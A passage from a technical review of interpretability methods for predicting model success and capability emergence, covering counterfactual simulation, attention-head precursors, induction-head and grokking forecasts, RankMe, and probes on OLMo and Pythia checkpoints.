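On ordinary price questions, the last-token probe did better than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907), but with a new currency symbol it did worse. The model's confidence also became less useful as the inputs became more unusual. In one set of RAVEL tests, the worked examples in the prompt all used cities from a single country. The model was 89% accurate when those cities were Vietnamese and 72% accurate when they were Surinamese. The AUROC of its confidence in the first few tokens fell from 0.903 with Vietnamese cities to 0.693 with Surinamese ones, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 for all seven countries tested.

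Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This appears to mean 0.138 on the AUROC scale, since the best single earlier method, confidence in the first few tokens, averages 0.723 over the ten changes. A stricter comparison uses the best earlier method for each change, although nobody would know in advance which that was. For the seven changes in the table, those scores average 0.801, and counterfactual simulation averages 0.881.

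The gain is small on MMLU. The high-level model for that task describes only how the network selects an answer option, because questions on law and algebra have little else in common. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. The method helps most on simple tasks for which researchers can write down nearly the whole procedure.

These tests also involve altered inputs, not new task families. Each task had its own high-level model and its own directions. The experiment doesn't test whether directions found on price questions predict success at anything other than comparing numbers.

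### Is it the causal location that helps?

Counterfactual simulation differs from a last-token probe in both what it measures and how it turns the measurement into a score. Huang and colleagues also applied an ordinary correctness probe at the places where they had located the causal variables, which helps separate the two differences. For MMLU and UnlearnHP, that place is the last token of the prompt, so the comparison is uninformative. The other three tasks provide six changes, and the probe at the causal location did better than the last-token probe on all six, averaging 0.809 against 0.697. This is fairly direct evidence that the location matters even when the scoring method stays the same.

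Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the approach on computer programs. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged each one with a single yes or no. The researchers predicted whether that verdict was right. They fitted the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on a different language and different problems.

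For Qwen3-Coder, value probing scored 0.728 in the new language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for the model's confidence. On average, it beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. The learned subspace's small size doesn't explain the gain, because random subspaces that also had six dimensions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. Once DAS had found the subspace, reading it gave the same average AUROC as intervening by copying it into 16 other examples.

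The advantage was narrow, however. For gpt-oss, no causal method was significantly ahead. No method reliably predicted the verdicts when the researchers moved from one programming benchmark to another, and the causal methods were no better than the others at predicting whether a program passed its tests. Even for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, value probing had no advantage in comparisons between programs written for the same problem, where all the trained methods scored about 0.62. Its advantage came mainly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable.

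gpt-oss also shows that a part of the network can control an answer without revealing whether the answer is right. At some layers, interventions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but the AUROC in a new language was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than for random subspaces. At two earlier layers the interventions worked far less often, and the AUROC was higher, at 0.56 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in some early layers of Llama. They suggest that the network computes the variables there easily, whether or not it goes on to give the right answer. A variable that takes the same form in successes and failures can't separate them, however strongly it affects the output.

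### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, using training data that fit two different rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
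|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | training |
|)) | false | false | training |
|)( | true | false | new strings only |

A model can label every training string correctly using either rule. Only strings like the last one show which rule it follows, and the researchers kept 1,000 of these for testing.

They trained 270 models that varied in number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads per layer (units that each carry out attention separately), weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random starting weights, and order of training data. All of them correctly labelled at least 99% of held-out strings similar to the training data, but they differed greatly from one another on the new strings. Sixty-six followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, mostly labelled strings by whether the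 first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut that would have failed on the training strings.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to each bracket from the end of the string, where the model outputs its label. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every non-violation, or gives every violation less. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the training-like strings that contain both violations and non-violations. They predict that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule.

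### How good the forecasts are

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. But 32% of all the models that followed it this often had no hierarchical head, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of how a model will behave than its presence.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models, comparing the hierarchical head with two other predictors. One uses general attention statistics that don't refer to nesting, and the other uses only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a model follows the nesting rule.

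| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models from a held-out training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained in familiar ways, the training settings predict the rule better than the attention patterns do, and they can be known without looking inside the network. The test nearly guarantees the settings' fall to 0.54, because each held-out group contains 30 models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. Only the number of heads varies within a group, and it had no significant effect on the rule. The attention patterns' score of 0.73 is more useful. It shows that they distinguish, to a moderate degree, between models that share the same number of layers and weight decay and differ mostly by chance, so they have incremental validity beyond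 the settings.

The general statistics did at least as well as the hierarchical head. Researchers therefore did not need to interpret what the heads were doing to make the forecast, though an interpretation made the forecast easier to understand.

In a second experiment, 79 small language models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule would wrongly move "doesn't" to the front. The predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the question, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of training-like sentences.

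Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head. Of these, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, making up 85% of all the models that did. So 53 models followed the rule in total, including 8 of the 20 without the head. Using the head to predict whether a model follows the rule would be right for 72% of the 79 models, compared with 67% for guessing that every model does, so the head is somewhat predictive, but less than it appears from the first two percentages.

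### Removing the heads

If a hierarchical head implements the nesting rule, disabling it should make a model follow the rule less often. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a bracket model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The result depended on which of two types of hierarchical head the model had.

Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the intervention, as expected if the heads help implement the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the intervention. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves suppressed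 that behaviour. Disabling one head at a time gave the same results, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

For this comparison, however, Li and colleagues classified the heads by what they did on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-like strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on training-like strings, which is all that a real forecast can use, disabling either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. So the heads that suppress the rule are not quite the same as the heads used to forecast it. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a behaviour while working against it, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts themselves came from such patterns.

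The question-formation models are a clearer case of heads that predict behaviour without any apparent causal role. Disabling the predictive heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by +0.002 or −0.007, depending on the method, and neither change was significant. The heads may still have contributed, since other parts of the network may have taken over their work once they were disabled. In the bracket models, evening out attention reduced accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6% but had large effects on new strings, so a test on familiar inputs alone would not have shown what the heads were doing.

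### Realism and instrumentalism about internal measures

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a theory's success shows. Realists hold that concepts such as quarks or gravity pick out real things, and that this is why theories using them predict so well. Instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict observations, and needn't describe anything hidden behind them. A realist would say that a measure of a model's internals predicts its performance because researchers have found a mechanism the model really uses, while an instrumentalist would accept a measure that predicts well without requiring that it reflect such a mechanism.

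Li and colleagues explicitly take the instrumentalist side. Huang and colleagues explain their results in realist terms, arguing that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour.

The practical case for realism is that measuring features a model does not use can give wrong forecasts when inputs change. Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that, in a model judging whether facts are true, changing features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. An unfamiliar input could do the same, changing the forecast when the behaviour had not changed. Measuring only the features that drive behaviour avoids this problem and may lose little accuracy. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) removed directions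 that helped to detect a concept but had little causal effect, detection accuracy fell by only 3%. In image recognition, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) scored models by whether the same internal pathways drive their predictions in different kinds of image. On three benchmarks, this score estimated accuracy on the new images better than methods based on confidence or on how much the images had changed.

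Success of this kind still doesn't show that the high-level model is a true description of the network. Lee and colleagues point out that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real mechanism. Researchers also explain behaviours by isolating a small part of the network, called a circuit. If a circuit were the whole mechanism, it would reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026), circuits from GPT-2 small for indirect object identification gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

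Yet, judging by the same numbers, these circuits would be good predictors of the model's errors. Flagging an answer as doubtful whenever the circuit and the full model disagreed would catch 58% to 89% of the errors and wrongly flag at most 2.7% of the correct answers. Counterfactual simulation similarly treats an error as a departure from the mechanism behind the model's successes. A partial mechanism may be enough to predict errors this way, a view closer to the instrumentalist reading than Huang and colleagues' own account is.

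Instrumentalism also has a drawback. If a measure has no known link to behaviour, successful prediction is the only reason to trust it. Being able to read a variable inside a model is not enough to establish that link. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted probes to early and late versions of the Pythia language models and could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 throughout. However, in the earliest version of the largest model, the model's own answer scores were close to chance. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

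### A common cause

So a measure can predict a behaviour without identifying a cause of it, and identifying a cause doesn't guarantee good prediction. One way to reconcile the studies is that a predictive pattern and the behaviour it predicts may share a cause. Li and colleagues cite the example of people with red hair, who respond differently to some painkillers. Dyeing their hair wouldn't change their response, because inherited genes affect both.

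The sign-matching heads may work in the same way. Suppose that half of a set of models learn to represent how deeply brackets nest, which alone would lead them to follow the nesting rule on 90% of the new strings. As a by-product, they also develop a sign-matching head, which interferes and lowers the figure to 80%. The other models have neither the representation nor the head, and follow the rule on 10%. Before anyone looks for the head, the best forecast for a model is the average of the two groups, 45%. Finding the head raises the forecast to 80%, even though removing it would make the model follow the rule more often, on 90% of the strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning how brackets nest, as in this example, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

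On this account, something real inside the model explains the prediction, as the realist says, but the instrumentalist is right that the measure doesn't have to be that thing. The head may be a side effect of representing nesting. If so, it would no longer predict the rule if a change in architecture or training produced models that represent nesting without developing the head, while a measure of the representation itself should still work. One could test this by discouraging sign-matching attention during training and checking which models still learn to nest.

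The two main studies also predict different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues compare many models that differ because of their training, and a side effect of training can reveal a model's rule. Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model with fixed weights. A side effect could help predict those answers only if it varied with success from question to question, and still did so after the wording changed. The bracket experiments give no reason to expect that. For predicting a single model's answers to altered questions, the evidence favours measures of causal variables, though mostly on simple tasks whose mechanism researchers already largely understand.

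*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test of this kind, using olympiad mathematics. It takes problems that a model solves and creates new versions by changing quantities, such as the side lengths of a triangle. Competitors have to predict from the model's internals whether it will still solve most of the new versions. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe on the last token of the input was right in up to 58% of cases, and a classifier using the model's confidence during its reasoning was right in up to 69%. Both estimates are rough, with reported margins of 7.5 and 10 points. Neither baseline uses a causal mechanism. To apply counterfactual simulation here, someone would first have to propose a high-level model of how the network solves olympiad problems.

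## Controlled training runs: signs that come before a capability

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers forecast when a model in training will gain a capability. Testing such forecasts takes many training runs, including some where the capability never appears, so most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves. These researchers have mainly studied two sudden changes. In one, a model learns to continue a repeated pattern. In the other, called grokking, a model memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones.

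### How a model continues a repeated pattern

Suppose a model reads the random sequence "lamp tin fox oak lamp" and has to predict the next word. Nothing it memorised in training can help, but "tin" followed "lamp" last time, so "tin" is the best guess. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how transformers produce this guess with two attention heads in different layers:

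1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information forward. The activation at "tin" then contains a record that "lamp" came before it.
2. At the second "lamp", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token that carries this record, which is "tin", and raises the probability of "tin" as the next word.

The induction head needs the record that the previous-token head leaves, so a model with a single layer ordinarily can't form this mechanism.

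Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training in models with more than one layer, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. The abruptness may come from the interaction of three components that each develop smoothly, according to experiments on two-layer models in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

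### Progress hidden behind a flat curve

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of all possible pairs. The network had memorised these pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its accuracy on other pairs became high only after about epoch 10,000.

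By then the network was adding numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles, using five different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two measures computable at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the general method even for pairs it has memorised.

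Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was learning the general method during this period. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

These measures explain a transition only after it has happened, because computing them requires the frequencies of the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that this limitation is typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

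Earlier work had given some reason to think such forecasts were possible. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained networks to determine whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contained an even or odd number of ones. For most of training the networks did no better than chance, and then their error fell quickly. No run succeeded early in a million trials, although some would have by luck if training were a random search. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took about equally long. The starting weights therefore largely determined when the capability appeared, so each run has something specific to it that a forecaster could detect.

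### What the training settings already predict

For induction heads, a forecaster has to beat a simple equation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that if each training update uses *B* sequences of *C* tokens, then

updates until induction heads form ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the equation gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of sequences reduces the number of updates by 23%. Model size made no significant difference. The equation's predicted training token counts correlated with the observed counts at 0.986, across settings from 500 to 2 million tokens per update.

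Because the range is so wide, the correlation can be high even if the equation is far off for a single model. The Pythia language models trained on 1,024 sequences of about 2,048 tokens per update. For that setup, the equation predicts that induction heads appear at roughly 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of them at 1.07 billion.

The effect of context length also depends on the task. In the equation, which is based on ordinary text, induction heads form earlier when sequences are longer. But Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified task mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the time until induction heads form grows with the square of the sequence length.

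The equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't account for differences caused by the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. A precursor that predicts those differences therefore has incremental validity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the starting weights also affect when other language-model capabilities arrive. Copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint produced a capability earlier than usual, which is good evidence that learning those patterns was the bottleneck. But the patterns normally appeared at the same time as the capability, so they would give little warning. A useful precursor has to be a part of the mechanism that forms before the capability appears, as the previous-token head does.

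### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds on an artificial language. Each token's likely successors depend only on the token itself, and passages often repeat within a text. In the original design, a model could learn to look back a fixed number of positions instead of forming an induction head, so Howe varied the distance between repeats.

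The copy advantage measures how much a repeat helps the model's predictions. The capability counted as present once the copy advantage was at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. A gain of 2 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 7.4. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

Copying arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival times (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), and the median lead was 975 steps. The alarm based on training loss matched this correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even with a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight. In the worst case, it went off 25 steps after copying had arrived. Small early gains in copying did not predict when the capability would arrive (correlation −0.03).

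The precursor also made the forecasts much more precise. Without it, an interval covering all 30 arrivals would have to be 1,750 steps wide. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval around the forecast that should contain the arrival 90% of the time. This interval was 300 steps wide and contained the arrival in all 15 of the other runs, though with so few tests the true coverage could be as low as about 82%. However, the alarm comes late, when roughly five-sixths of the wait is over.

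### Runs in which copying can't develop

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models in which induction heads could not form. Ten learned the same language without repeats, so nothing in their training rewarded copying, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. In the ten two-layer models, the strongest previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in those ten models anyway. They didn't, because unless passages repeat, the current token in this language is enough to predict the next one as well as possible, and attending to the token before it doesn't help. This made the false-alarm test easy to pass. In ordinary English, the word after "of" depends heavily on whether the word before "of" was "University" or "cup", so previous-token heads would improve a model's predictions even if it never learned to copy.

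Howe therefore altered the language so that the next token also depended on the previous one. In ten blocked runs with this language, the simple alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe then applied a stricter rule, which also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour at the same evaluation. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying could develop, it ranked the arrival times in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had written down the stricter rule before training these models, so it was not fitted to their results.

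Both conditions are needed, because an alarm based on the behavioural sign alone also went off too early in two of the ten runs where copying could develop. But the stricter alarm no longer relies only on internal measurements. It works only if the behaviour starts to change gradually before the capability counts as present, which may not happen for some capabilities.

Across all of Howe's language experiments, the stricter rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

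### Blind tests and a scaling rule

The 30 runs all had the same settings, so Howe tested the original rule, unchanged, on new runs. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe recorded the rule in a public code repository before the new runs existed, though no outside party registered it.

The capability appeared within the interval in all ten runs with a wider model and fewer repeats in the text, and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language of the same type. Each test also included three blocked runs, and none of the six produced a false alarm.

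These changes happened to leave the overall pace of learning much the same. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the gap between the warning sign and the capability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Predicting a fixed gap of 975 steps would have been badly wrong in such runs.

What stayed roughly constant was the ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to arrival, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives

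arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

Under the scaling rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means the capability should appear near step 5,950. A fixed gap would give step 5,975, which is so close that the earlier tests could not distinguish the two rules. For an alarm at step 15,000, the scaling rule gives step 17,850 and the fixed gap gives step 15,975.

Howe tested the scaling rule blind at a new learning rate, predicting that the arrival step would be between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs fell inside this range, with ratios of 1.160 to 1.226. But the range is wide, because it spans the ratios from all 80 earlier runs. For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted arrival is between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This 1,250-step window is four times as wide as the original interval and not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the first and last of the 30 original arrivals. The scaling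 rule is therefore most useful under new settings, where there are no earlier runs to base a prediction on.

Nobody has explained why the ratio is about 0.84. Howe hypothesizes that the things a network could learn next compete for its updates.

### Forecasts of grokking that failed

Howe had first tried to forecast grokking, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Interventions in some of these runs changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of 100.

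On digit runs like those used to build it, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before grokking. It gave no warning when an intervention held the overall size of the weights at a level where ordinary runs never grok, because it relied on weight size to limit false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave warnings, but it was prone to false alarms in data where failed runs looked like successful ones.

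The arithmetic runs were even harder to forecast. Some blocked runs had formed all the internal structure that normally accompanies grokking, and they showed more apparent progress than successful runs did just before grokking. No forecaster kept its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic didn't work on digits, or vice versa. Another measure, which needed no labelled data, had given 34,200 steps of warning in validation, but in fresh runs it mostly detected the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

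One approach still worked when the weight size changed. Howe combined the simple probe with a rule from earlier research about which weight sizes allow grokking. The combination warned of grokking a median of 12,400 steps ahead and missed no run where it occurred. As with the stricter alarm for copying, the choice of signals was based on knowledge of the mechanism.

Xu (2026) measures a different signal in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. Xu updates the network on one batch of training data and then another, repeats this from the same starting weights with the order reversed, and measures how far apart the two results are. In all 26 runs where Xu could date both a sharp rise in this difference and grokking, the rise came first. The tasks were turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

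In Howe's copying experiments, the lead is a roughly constant share of the wait. Xu finds that the share grows as training gets slower. For the command task, the fitted formula is

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18.

For a run that groks at step 10,000, the formula gives a lead of about 7,800 steps. The formula explains 99% of the variation in lead times on a logarithmic scale, but it can't be right for slow runs. If a run groks after about step 39,000, the formula places the early sign before the start of training, which is impossible, and Xu's slowest run grokked at about step 115,000. These experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms, because only two of their 29 runs failed to grok.

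### Checks on Pythia and OLMo

The public Pythia and OLMo models can be used to test whether previous-token heads also appear before copying in ordinary language models. Howe examined five Pythia models. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, while the copy advantage was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had risen to 9.7 nats. In four of the five models, the previous-token score gave an earlier alarm than the best training-loss threshold.

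The results for OLMo were similar. At 8 billion tokens, Howe found a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats, still below the threshold of 2, which the model had passed by 12 billion. Aoyama and colleagues had thought that induction heads probably formed before OLMo's earliest public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. In OLMo 2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, but copying was not. The next checkpoint Howe reports is at 21 billion, so the precursor's lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens.

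The order of events therefore holds in three families of language model, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure lead times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs with different seeds for each of five model sizes, so Howe's further objection, that public collections contain only one run for each configuration, isn't quite true. But these models have no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Copying arrived in that interval in all five of the models Howe examined, so differences in timing between seeds would probably be invisible.

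The smallest Pythia model later lost part of the capability, as its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Even a correct forecast of when a capability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### A measure that needs no known mechanism

Previous-token scores are useful only for capabilities that depend on previous-token heads. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa proposes a measure meant to work for any task. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and size.

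The measure, called RankMe, estimates how many directions a set of activations occupies. Billa ran each model on 200 examples of a task and collected the final-layer activations in a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

RankMe = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ).

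If four directions have equal singular values, each *p* is 0.25 and RankMe is 4. If one direction has a *p* of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, RankMe is 1.18, because the activations lie close to a single line.

RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, then recovered. Billa counts a capability as acquired when accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints. For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at the middle level of difficulty, Billa reports that this fall came before acquisition in 100% of cases at every model size. In another of Billa's tables, which includes all three levels of difficulty, the figure is 89% for two of the five sizes covered.

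### Does the collapse predict anything?

If the collapse always comes in the first 1,000 steps, it will precede anything that a model learns later. Billa also classed the tasks as easy or hard by when the models learned them, so the collapse almost automatically precedes the hard ones.

Billa raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps of every run, so the end of this warm-up can't predict whether a particular model will learn to multiply. Yet it passes the same test. At the middle level of difficulty, models of all six sizes acquire all three hard tasks after the warm-up ends. With all three levels included, the warm-up ends before acquisition in 100% of cases at three sizes and 89% at the other two, exactly the rates for RankMe.

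Billa's study also has few cases for testing false alarms. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, although its activations collapsed like those of all the other models. Billa left this case out of the success rate because there was no time of acquisition to record. Under Howe's definitions, it would count as a false alarm unless more training would have produced the capability.

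The depth of the collapse does not help predict timing either. The lowest RankMe value separated easy tasks from hard ones in 93% of comparisons, but within each group it predicted the order in which tasks were learned no better than chance. It may still carry information about the tasks. For modular arithmetic it was close to 2 at every size. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks solve such problems using angles on a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

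Billa's evidence from larger models comes from a logical deduction task given to two Pythia models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe, at step 32 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy late in training | 28% at step 100,000, then down to 4% | 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

Billa reports that the collapse and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the larger model acquired the capability. The smaller model went through nearly the same collapse at the same step but never reliably acquired it, so a developer watching RankMe at step 1,000 could not have told which model would succeed.

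The collapse may be a normal part of early training. Van der Wal and colleagues describe earlier research which found that language models at first predict tokens mainly by how common they are. A model at that stage treats most inputs alike, which would make its activations similar across inputs.

A fall in rank can have other causes too. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), weight decay alone reduced the effective rank of one weight matrix to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked. Rank fell further in networks that grokked, and this further fall was much smaller in networks that only memorised. But it came after the transition had started, so it was not an early sign of grokking. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured the rank of the matrix that turns a model's final activations into predictions.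 Performance on unfamiliar text tracked the model's ordinary loss, not this rank.

### Tokens and whole answers

Billa's other evidence comes from probes that identified right answers before the models could reliably give them. On problems that multiplied a one-digit number by a two-digit one, the 7.4-million-parameter model was 48% accurate at the last checkpoint before acquisition, while the probe was 81% accurate.

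The two figures aren't directly comparable because the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored on each token separately. If the answer has three tokens and errors on them are independent, a probe that gets 81% of tokens right would get 0.81³, or about 53%, of whole answers right, which would remove most of the apparent gap.

The early warning doesn't disappear for every task. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the smallest model got none of its five-digit copying problems entirely right, while the probe had a token accuracy of 81%. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get about 35% of whole answers right (0.81⁵), so the activations probably contained information that the model was not yet using. The warning was short, though, because the model passed 50% accuracy at the next checkpoint, 100 steps later. On some tasks the probe also did well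 on networks with random weights, so not all of its accuracy reflects what the model had learned.

### Larger models and unknown mechanisms

Howe's copying experiments are the best evidence that an internal measure can forecast when a capability will arrive. But they cover only one capability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and they rely on a precursor that Olsson and colleagues had already identified. Nobody knows the precursors of most capabilities developers would want to forecast. Finding one can take a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues note that their own analysis did, though it applies only to small networks on a single arithmetic task.

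The tests for false alarms are also harder to run on large models. A developer typically trains its largest model once, so there is no set of seeds for calibrating an interval and no copy in which the capability is blocked. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing whatever in the training data teaches the capability. For copying, that meant removing repeated passages. It is much less clear what to remove to stop a model from learning logical deduction, and removing enough text to do so might also change the model in other ways.

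One alternative is to calibrate a rule on small models and apply it to a large one. This would work only if the ratio of arrival time to alarm time were the same in both, which we can't determine from the public checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score had passed the alarm threshold by step 512 and copying arrived between steps 512 and 1,000, which is consistent with a ratio of 1.19 but also with many others.

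## Language-model checkpoints: carrying a probe forward in training

The public checkpoints of large models are too far apart to pinpoint when a capability appears, but researchers can use them to test whether a probe still works after further training. Liu and colleagues did this with the open models OLMo 3 (the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions) and Apertus-8B.

### A probe that reads every layer

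Their probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the model. Each of its layers takes the probe's own running state, adds a compressed copy of the model's activations at the matching layer, and processes the sum:

state(k) = layer k applied to [state(k−1) + W(k) h(k)].

Here h(k) is the model's activations at layer *k* for every token of the question, and W(k) is a learned matrix that shrinks them to the probe's smaller width. After the last layer, the probe converts its state at the final token into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the model's success rate. Training minimised the squared difference between this estimate and the share of sampled answers that were correct.

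The table gives the AUROC on held-out questions at step 800,000 of OLMo 3 7B's training. A question counts as a success if at least half of its sampled answers were right. BBH contains varied reasoning puzzles, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Small transformer | Linear probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.459 |
| GSM8K | 1,300 | 0.783 | 0.504 | 0.619 |
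| MATH | 500 | 0.778 | 0.471 | 0.618 |
| BBH | 1,400 | 0.801 | 0.731 | 0.522 |
| HumanEval | 64 | 0.916 | 0.597 | 0.705 |
| MBPP | 250 | 0.782 | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Average | | 0.789 | 0.581 | 0.580 |

The average gives HumanEval's 64 problems the same weight as MMLU's 14,000 questions, where the probe does worst. Liu and colleagues report no error bars, and the HumanEval scores vary widely between checkpoints. A probe fitted at step 200,000 scores 0.920 on HumanEval at step 800,000 and 0.784 at step 1,000,000.

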